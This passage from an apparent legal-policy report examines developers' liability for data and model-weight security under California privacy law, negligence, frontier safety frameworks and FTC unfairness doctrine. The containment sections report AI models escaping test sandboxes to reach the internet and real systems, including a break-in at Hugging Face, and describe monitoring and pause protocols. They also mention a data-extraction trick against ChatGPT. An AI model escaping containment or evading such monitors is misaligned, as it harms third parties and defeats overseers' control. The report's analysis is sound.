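|---|---|---|
| Consumers, at the minimum | $107 | $4.28 million |
| Consumers, at the maximum | $799 | $31.96 million |
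| The state, if each person counts as one violation | up to $2,663 | up to $106.5 million |

The figure in the last row is the least certain because it depends on how a regulator or court counts violations. In a private suit, the court picks a sum within the range based on factors such as how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how much the company can afford. Settlements are usually much smaller than the maximum.

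These are small amounts for a frontier developer. If the developer put the chance of such a breach at 5% a year, the maximum consumer award would add about $1.6 million to its expected annual costs. But the total grows with the number of victims, and if 10 million Californians were affected, it would range from $1.07 billion to $7.99 billion.

An ordinary leak of chat logs probably wouldn't reach those figures. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.150*, the right to sue covers only narrowly defined personal information that was neither encrypted nor redacted. The data must include something like a name together with a Social Security number, a bank login, biometric data or medical information, or an email address with the password to the account. Embarrassing conversations about someone's marriage wouldn't qualify, though conversations about their illness might if they were linked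 to a name.

### Audits and safe harbours

California has also begun to require evidence of security from companies even if they have not had a breach. Its cybersecurity audit rules took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Workplace Privacy Report, they cover companies with annual revenue above $26.625 million that process personal information on more than 250,000 Californian consumers or households, or sensitive information on more than 50,000. The rules also cover companies that make most of their money by selling or sharing personal information.

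The larger AI developers with consumer products are almost certainly subject to California's cybersecurity audit requirements. Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026) gives April 1, 2028 as the first deadline, for companies with revenue above $100 million in 2026. Their first audit will cover 2027. Smaller companies have until 2029 or 2030.

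Faegre Drinker (2025) counts 18 areas that CCPA cybersecurity audits must cover and notes that the auditor may be an employee, as long as they are independent. Mondaq's *Understanding CCPA Cybersecurity Audits* adds that the auditor can't rely mainly on management's word, and that the report must describe any gaps and the company's plan to close them. An executive then certifies the audit to the state under penalty of perjury.

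The audit report may matter more than the certificate. Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) predicts that audit reports will become key documents in lawsuits after cyberattacks, and recommends a practice audit under a lawyer's supervision. Companies that might have avoided writing down their weaknesses will now have to do so every year. If a company leaves a known gap open and a thief uses it, a plaintiff will be able to prove breach of duty much more easily.

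A 2018 Ohio law encourages companies to adopt cybersecurity programmes without requiring them to. A company sued in tort over a data breach has a defence if it had a written programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as those published by NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. How much the programme must do depends on the company's size and resources and on how sensitive the data are. Utah has a similar defence, while Connecticut protects such companies only from punitive damages.

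Supporters of these laws argue that they make an uncertain standard predictable and reward companies for spending on security before a breach. But a framework can lag behind attackers. Ocean Bank lost its case even though its technology complied with federal guidance. An Ohio court could reach the same result only by finding that the bank had not followed its own programme. Ohio's defence also covers only claims about stolen personal information, so a developer couldn't use it when sued by a stranger injured with stolen model weights. RAND's security levels are not on Ohio's list of frameworks either.

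### Negligence suits over leaked data

People whose data is leaked can also sue for negligence, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court gave such plaintiffs an important win in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Hackers had stolen the names, Social Security numbers, tax records and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of this data to file false tax returns. UPMC had required the employees to provide the information to get their jobs, and they alleged that it had neither encrypted the data properly nor set up adequate firewalls.

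The lower courts dismissed the suit, partly because they didn't want to create a new duty that could produce a flood of litigation. The Supreme Court said no new duty was needed, because UPMC had collected the data and stored them on internet-connected computers, and anyone whose own conduct creates a risk must take reasonable care. The hackers' crime didn't excuse UPMC, because careless storage made such a crime foreseeable. The economic loss rule didn't bar the claim either, because the duty existed independently of any contract.

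That reasoning would also help someone suing over stolen model weights. But UPMC's employees were a known group that had entrusted their data to their employer, while a stranger injured with a stolen model has no prior connection with the developer. *Dittman* also binds only Pennsylvania's courts.

In 2026, federal judges reached different results in two negligence suits over data breaches. A Florida judge let negligence and contract claims proceed against the education company Kaplan over a 2025 breach but blocked the plaintiffs' California privacy claim for now, as Law360's *EdTech Provider Kaplan Must Face Trimmed Data Breach Suit* reported. A Michigan judge permanently dismissed a negligence suit by patients against Arbor Associates, a healthcare analytics company. Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good* says that the patients complained of an increase in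 spam calls, which the judge did not accept as an adequate injury.

Even a viable claim may be worth little. In litigation over a breach at the software vendor Accellion, a California federal judge had allowed a class action only for nominal damages, a token sum awarded for a wrong without measuring the loss. The plaintiffs returned with a new damages expert, but according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*, the judge refused to change the order. California's fixed sums avoid the difficulty of proving the value of a leaked Social Security number for thousands of people at once, which is particularly hard if other thieves had already stolen the same number.

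### Standing

US federal courts can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only those 1,853 could recover damages for the false reports. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that someone would see the error, but a risk of harm that never materialised was not enough for damages. Such a risk might support an injunction if the harm were imminent and substantial.

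Data breaches often leave victims whose data has been stolen but not yet used to open a bank account in their name. These victims can argue that they should be able to sue because their information has left the company and reached a criminal. Federal appeals courts have accepted versions of this argument. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit let a former employee sue after a gang had posted her data on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen information. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the First Circuit let two women sue, one because someone had used her data to file a false tax return and the other because she had spent time guarding against misuse. Courts are more sceptical if nobody has misused or published any of the stolen data.

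A statute can't solve this problem simply by setting a dollar amount for each violation. *Ramirez* involved a federal law that offered consumers between $100 and $1,000 each, and the Supreme Court still required a real injury. The claims of the 40,000 Californians in the invented example could therefore fail in federal court, even though state law sets minimum damages of $107 each. They could sue in California state court, where the federal test doesn't apply. Companies usually try to move large class actions to federal court, but if they then show that the plaintiffs lack standing, the federal judge normally has to send the case back.

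VB's claim would probably have been harder to pursue in an American federal court than in Bulgaria. Under the GDPR, her fear of blackmail could count as damage even if nobody had misused her data, whereas an American judge would ask what the thieves had done with the data.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP got into LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how the group used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two versions of the library that collected passwords and access keys from any computer that ran them. The two versions were online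 for about 40 minutes. The Next Web gives the date as March 27, while one complaint against Mercor puts the intrusion at around March 24.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer questions about the gang's claims, reported Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. According to court filings and the hackers, the haul included:

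- about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents
- a 211-gigabyte database of users
- 939 gigabytes of source code

The data in the Mercor breach may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm representing some of the plaintiffs, also lists background checks, bank details, facial biometrics, and screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' own devices.

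Contractors began suing Mercor on April 1. HR Dive counted at least four class actions in the federal court for Northern California that month, while *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, counted at least seven. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports claims including negligence, breach of an implied contract, invasion of privacy and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs want court orders against the company and compensation for the cost of detecting and recovering from identity theft. Hausfeld's suit, filed on April 21, also relies on the federal law governing background checks. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists a Texas suit that also names Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM, and Delve, a start-up that sells compliance services.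 At the end of April 2026 the cases had only just begun, and no court had tested the allegations.

Mercor has pointed out that it was one of thousands of companies affected. That is useful evidence of custom, since many firms evidently installed new versions of LiteLLM as soon as they appeared, but it doesn't settle whether doing so was reasonable. Waiting a day before installing a routine update would have avoided the bad versions and been a very small burden, although the same delay would be dangerous when an update fixes a serious flaw.

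The plaintiffs will also ask why stolen keys gave access to so much. Lisa Gill's complaint alleges that Mercor had no multifactor authentication and did not encrypt sensitive data, according to *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the vendor Captain Compliance. If that is true, Mercor lacked even a basic SL1 control, and the missing encryption would also help satisfy a condition for statutory damages in California. But Gill lives in Hawaii, and only California residents can claim those damages. If a tenth of the 40,000 people live in California, the statutory damages would total between $428,000 and $3.2 million.

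The stolen files may also reveal how the AI companies that use Mercor select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Data-protection law gives these companies no claim over any exposed methods, so they would have to rely on their contracts with Mercor or on trade secret law.

### Penalties against AI developers

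No data-protection regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer for weak security itself. The closest cases arose from a bug in March 2023 that briefly let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and the payment details of a small share of subscribers. South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for not reporting the leak of 687 Korean users' data in time. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for not notifying it of the same incident, but the decision was mainly about how OpenAI had used personal data for training and what it had told people. OpenAI contested the Italian fine in court.

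These cases are weak evidence about how regulators would treat a serious theft, because the bug was in an open-source library and exposed relatively little. A missed reporting deadline does seem easier for a regulator to prove than inadequate security, even if the company has the burden of showing that its measures were appropriate.

### Do model weights contain personal data?

A model can memorise parts of its training data, even though nobody can look up a person in its weights as they could in a customer database. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training text, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

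European regulators have disagreed about whether a language model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, because a large language model breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them. On that view, the GDPR does not cover a developer's storage of the weights, though it may still cover the model's answers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was stricter in *Opinion 28/2024*, published that December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those people's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must decide this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

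Someone who steals a model's weights has more ways to extract personal data than a customer does. The thief can remove the filters that stop the model from repeating private details, retrain it, or inspect the weights directly. A model that seems anonymous through a chat window might therefore fail the test for anonymity if theft is reasonably likely, and developers say that well-funded attackers want their weights.

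If the weights do contain personal data, Article 32 governs how the developer stores them. The developer would normally have to report a theft within 72 hours, and a regulator could demand better protection before any theft. In California, a 2024 amendment to the CCPA similarly recognises that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the CCPA's right to sue over breaches still uses a narrower definition of personal information, so people could rarely sue over stolen weights.

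The remaining difficulty is how much security Article 32 would demand. A plaintiff could argue that a dangerous model needs protection to match, because the article refers to risks to "natural persons", not just to the people whose data the company holds. But the CJEU told courts to consider the consequences of a personal data breach. If a gang attacks a hospital with a stolen model, the patients are harmed by the model's hacking ability, not by any personal data it contains. A developer could remove all personal data from its training data, which would take the weights outside the GDPR, and the stolen model would be just as useful to the gang.

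## What voluntary safety frameworks promise on security

Data-protection law largely leaves open how well a developer must guard a model that could attack hospitals. Developers' published safety frameworks come closer to answering that question. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Each framework calls for extra safeguards when a model has dangerous abilities.

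### Protecting the weights

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The lowest trigger is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the safeguards it calls ASL-3. In October 2024, in descriptions it called non-binding, Anthropic said it planned to give nobody standing access to the model weights, require several people to approve each temporary grant of access, and use fake weights as bait for intruders.

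Two higher triggers are a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, and AI research so automated that it roughly doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic thinks a developer at either point would probably need security in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to defend against leading state agencies. But SL4 is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own plans are ambitious security research and a complete log of critical development work, which AI systems would search for threats.

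In a November 10, 2026 filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it had reached the second of those triggers, the automated-research threshold, judging by what it expects from future models rather than by current ones. So Anthropic has publicly described the security that the industry needs at this stage but has not promised to have it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last fully revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, that requirement also applies to development. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capabilities in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity trigger security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical ones. It needed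 one by September 1, 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as Critical because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy new AI laws. If Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises it correctly, this document is more concrete about protecting weights, and includes encryption of unreleased weights and approval by several people for sensitive actions.

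Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework sets "critical capability levels", and for misuse risks it now aims for a standard called Security Level 2+. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These are mostly the attackers RAND puts at SL3, but promising extra measures against them is weaker than promising to withstand them.

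| Framework | Main trigger | Promise on weights | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for itself | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards or better | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| Anthropic, for the industry | New weapons of this kind, or highly automated AI research | Stop even well-resourced thieves | SL4 |
| OpenAI | High capability in a tracked area | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | None given |
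| Google DeepMind | Critical capability for misuse | SL2 plus measures against insiders and strong non-state groups | SL2+, close to SL3 |

The first row is an estimate because Anthropic doesn't translate ASL-3 into RAND's terms. The estimate is below SL3 because Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 left out sophisticated insiders, whom RAND includes at SL3. None of the three companies unconditionally promises to reach SL4.

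### Containing models under test

The frameworks have much less on containment. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that their AI systems won't carry out serious sabotage, using internal restrictions and monitoring if necessary. Anthropic itself plans to describe its monitoring in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on sandboxing, which means running models in isolated environments during training and tests. On July 30, according to a notice listed on its *Security* page, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems.

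Anthropic promises to maintain the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy departures from them, generally in the next report. It could therefore loosen its sandboxing and disclose the change months later without breaking this promise, although it also says it should try to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

OpenAI made its most detailed containment commitments outside the Preparedness Framework, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it now required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and was arranging its networks so that one compromised service would not open a route to the internet. Automated monitors would check every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) in which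 sufficiently capable models use tools. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

In November OpenAI went further, saying that it trained models offline, stopped work automatically if a model reached the internet, and could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news story, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

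In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind treats misaligned models and automated AI research as a single area of risk. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* notes that the company is still developing some of its monitoring tools.

### Who checks

In all three companies, insiders make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). At Google DeepMind, a corporate body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that severe risks are acceptably low, before general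 release.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide together whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic must also commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers couldn't judge it for themselves. The Trust can ask for a review at any time.

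METR has done two reviews of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the one on misaligned models but removed nothing, write Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In the other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but disagreed on a central point, since it thought they might already have crossed the research threshold. Anthropic had reported that progress was speeding up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version, Zinner reports, though most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. An outside reviewer can embarrass a company by disputing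 such a close judgment but can't make it adopt a safeguard.

### How the promises have moved

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats a model's refusals than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

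In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general promise to pause. It now commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and no competitor will soon catch up, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Both conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic judges whether it has met them.

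Anthropic's main explanation is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. The board must approve any further change after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February.

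OpenAI gave itself similar flexibility in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls the framework a living document. Google DeepMind has tightened its standard for misuse, but accepts that its security measures will be fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

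The companies have also paused more in practice. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. On November 30 Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and it might extend the delay in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's chief executive has called such steps voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down and that responsible practices at one company push others to match them. Voluntary steps help the public only while the company chooses to continue them. But it matters to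 a court that both companies have shown a pause is possible.

### Frameworks as evidence in a negligence case

An injured stranger can't sue over a broken framework alone, but the framework can help to prove carelessness.

A published security promise may be evidence of custom. METR lists the security of model weights among the elements that frameworks share, so a developer with no plan for weight theft would appear to depart from common practice. Beyond that, the companies' commitments differ, as METR stresses. These differences needn't defeat a plaintiff, because in *The T.J. Hooper* Judge Hand sided with the minority of tug owners who had radios. If an insider stole a model from a company whose standard didn't cover insiders, someone injured afterward could point to Google DeepMind's extra measures. However, custom depends on what firms do, and a published promise is only indirect evidence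 of that.

A framework can also show that the company foresaw the risk. Anthropic writes of people causing catastrophic harm "via theft of model weights", so it would struggle to argue that such a theft was unforeseeable. Its explanation for leaving out sophisticated insiders could help either side. The defence would present it as a reasoned decision about where to spend money, and the plaintiff as a written record that the company knew of a gap and left it open.

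American courts have long been wary of the argument that a company was negligent because it broke its own rules, which is the most tempting argument against a developer that violates its safety framework. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff use a streetcar company's rules for its staff as evidence of negligence, reasoning that a company might adopt stricter rules than the law requires and would stop doing so if they counted against it. Most courts now let jurors see such rules but don't treat them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a shopper slipped on a puddle, and the trial court told the jury it could consider violations of the store's manuals as evidence of carelessness. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the legal standard is what a reasonable person would have done, regardless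 of what Wal-Mart thought was best.

If OpenAI's monitors flagged a likely breach and staff let the model run for three hours, the 30-minute rule would make the lapse easy for a jury to understand. OpenAI could reply that its limit was stricter than ordinary care requires, and the plaintiff would need an expert to explain why half an hour was reasonable.

Anthropic's SL4 recommendation would be harder for a plaintiff to use. The plaintiff would call it an admission of how much security such models need, and Anthropic would answer that it had described what the whole industry should do together. That answer has some force, because falling behind competitors is part of the burden of a precaution. It is weaker in a case about a particular theft, because the worry that rivals would take the lead explains why a company keeps building models but doesn't by itself explain why it stores them less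 securely than it thinks they need. The better defence is that SL4 controls slow research and take years to install.

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. A plaintiff therefore couldn't use the August containment rules to prove that OpenAI was negligent in July, though the victim of an escape in October could rely on them. OpenAI also disclosed in August that its monitoring had not previously covered every run in which models used tools. A plaintiff would argue that this disclosure is admissible because it describes the old system, and the evidence rule excludes only the repair.

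A voluntary safety framework is least useful to victims of weight theft in proving duty, which is the hardest element for them. Someone who undertakes to protect others can owe them a duty of care, but usually only if the effort increased the danger or people relied on it. To show reliance, a hospital would have to prove something like having cut its own defences because it trusted a developer's promises, and few hospitals would cut their defences for that reason.

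### Does this reward vague promises?

If plaintiffs can use a framework against the company that wrote it, its lawyers will want it to contain as little as possible. A company clearly breaks a promise to pause within 30 minutes if it takes longer, but experts can dispute whether it kept a promise to make a "strong argument" for safety. The Minnesota judges feared something like this in 1898, and Anthropic's policy has moved in that direction, from lists of required controls for future models to arguments and roadmap goals that it says are "not hard commitments".

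There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits caused the change. Anthropic's stated reasons, competition and rigidity, would be enough to explain it without any threat of liability. OpenAI became more specific in August, a few weeks after an incident that made lawsuits more likely, but it was also under heavy public pressure at the time, so its behavior is a poor guide to what companies do in quiet years.

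Publishing nothing also carries legal risk. If most developers publish their approach to insider threats and one does not, the plaintiff's expert will compare it with the others, and the company will have no document showing that it considered the problem. A detailed framework can help the defence by showing that the company kept up with the threat, as offering dual control did for BancorpSouth.

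This works only while some companies remain specific. There are few frontier developers, and they read one another's policies. If they all retreated to general language, plaintiffs would have nothing to compare and would have to rely on outside benchmarks such as RAND's levels, which no developer has to accept. Plaintiffs could also demand the developer's internal documents. Even a company with a vague published policy needs specific internal rules to run a secure network, because its engineers need to know exactly who may copy the weights and when to shut down a test. A plaintiff whose case survives the first attempts to dismiss it can usually obtain those rules. The *Fonda* problem applies to them too, except that a developer can't do without them.

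Vague public wording therefore protects a developer mainly against people who never get that far and against regulators, who may treat a specific promise as deceptive if it proves false.

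## Unfair and deceptive security practices

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the regulator most likely to pursue a company for a false security promise. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Only the FTC can enforce it, so a customer or an injured third party can complain to the agency but can't sue under the Act.

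A practice is deceptive if a company makes a material claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people choose or do, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. A practice can be deceptive even if nobody has lost anything. A developer that falsely tells users it encrypts their conversations would have little defence. A false claim that two people must approve any copying of model weights is less clear-cut, because the developer could try to show that people who pay for a chatbot don't care who can copy its weights.

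The unfairness test also applies to companies that have made no promises. Under the wording Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The test is narrow because the FTC overreached in 1978, when it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children as unfair. Congress responded by cutting off the agency's funding, which shut it down for several days. The FTC set out the three conditions in a 1980 letter to two senators and stopped asking whether a practice was immoral.

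### Wyndham's three breaches

The FTC began bringing cases over weak data security in 2005, and nearly all the companies settled. The hotel group Wyndham fought. According to the FTC's complaint, hackers got into its network three times:

- In April 2008 they broke into a Phoenix hotel's network, guessed passwords until they reached an administrator's account, and sent unencrypted data from more than 500,000 accounts to a domain in Russia.
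- In March 2009 they took card details of about 50,000 customers from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, when customers complained about fraudulent charges.
- In late 2009 they took the card details of about 69,000 customers from 28 hotels, and Wyndham found out only after cardholders had complained to a credit card company.

The FTC alleged that the breaches of Wyndham's systems affected more than 619,000 consumers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, and that one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and the password for a system made by Micros. It also alleged that another hotel had connected to the network with an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update. But Wyndham's privacy policy promised "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls.

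In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that the FTC could treat weak security as an unfair practice. Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself, but the court knew of no authority for this. It noted that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm that someone else caused more directly, and that the FTC Act covers likely injuries as well as actual ones. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor. The court replied that a supermarket should not be immune if its peels made 619,000 customers fall, which was the number of customers affected by Wyndham's data breaches.

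Wyndham also argued that nobody had told it which controls it needed. The Third Circuit thought that a civil statute regulating business had to give only modest warning, and that this one did. A company can compare the likely harm to consumers at its current level of security with what stronger security would cost consumers. This test is close to the Hand formula, and it leaves some borderline cases. Wyndham's case wasn't borderline, because the FTC had alleged that it had no firewalls at critical points, and hackers had broken in three times.

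The court had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true because Wyndham was seeking dismissal before any evidence had been presented. Wyndham settled in December 2015 and agreed to maintain a security programme, so no court decided whether its security practices had been unfair.

### The order against LabMD

LabMD was a laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer. In 2005 someone, apparently the billing manager, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, against company policy. The program exposed her documents folder to a network with at least two million people online at any time. A 1,718-page file in the folder held the names, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. The security company Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged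 for the FTC to get the file.

An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case, finding no proof that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC's commissioners overruled the judge in 2016. They held that the exposure was itself a harm to privacy, and ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least twenty years, although LabMD had already stopped doing business.

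In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the FTC's order because it didn't forbid anything specific. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD lacked some control, x. The two sides' experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed x, and the order would give the judge no basis for deciding between them. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was helping to run the company.

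The clarity of an FTC order mattered because violating one could then bring a penalty of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a case limited to LimeWire might have supported an order to remove employees' ability to install unauthorised programs.

The Debevoise law firm's note *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's data-security settlements at the time had general terms like those in the LabMD order. The FTC has since written more detailed orders that require measures such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training.

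### What the FTC could order a developer to do

Courts accept a general standard when deciding whether a company has broken the law, but they expect an order governing its future conduct to be specific. In the Eleventh Circuit, an order to protect model weights "reasonably" would probably fail, while one that forbids copies of the weights on laptops, or requires test machines to have no route to the internet, would have a much better chance. RAND's controls would supply much of the wording. Specific orders risk becoming outdated, however. The 2005 banking guidance in the BancorpSouth case may have been out of date within five years, and FTC orders usually last twenty.

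The FTC could in principle act before anyone steals a model, since a likely injury is enough, but it is unclear how likely the injury must be. In LabMD's case, the FTC's commissioners argued that a small chance of a very large injury can count. The Eleventh Circuit doubted this when it suspended the FTC's order in 2016, because it didn't think "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer faces a 5% chance of weight theft each year, and a theft could cause $10 billion of harm. The FTC could answer that a 5% yearly chance adds up to about 40% over ten years, though that is still below 50%.

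The victims don't have to be the company's own customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held a company liable for running a website that let fraudsters print cheques on the bank accounts of people who had never used the site. This is a helpful precedent for strangers harmed by a stolen model, although Neovi kept supplying the tool after it knew about the fraud.

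The Eleventh Circuit also required that a practice be unfair under an established legal standard, found in a statute, the Constitution or the common law, and it took the standard in LabMD's case to be negligence. A developer could argue that if it has no duty under negligence law to protect strangers from thieves, the FTC has no standard to apply. The Third Circuit relied mainly on the cost-benefit test, which doesn't raise that problem.

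The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for breaking a rule or an order. At the 2018 rate, breaking one term of an order every day for a year would have cost up to $15.1 million. The rate has since risen with inflation, but a frontier developer could still easily afford the fines. An order matters more than the fines because it can require a security control that the developer would otherwise have skipped.

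### California's Unfair Competition Law

California has its own ban on unfair business practices, and more people can enforce it. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these is enough:

- **Unlawful** practices break some other law. The UCL borrows the violation and adds its own remedies.
- **Unfair** practices have no settled definition in consumer cases. Some California courts weigh the harm against the company's reasons, some require a link to an existing legal policy, and some use the FTC's three conditions.
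- **Fraudulent** practices are likely to deceive members of the public. The state doesn't have to show that they deceived anyone.

The state attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue on the public's behalf. Anyone else can sue only if they suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice. Voters added that condition in 2004, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses over technical violations.

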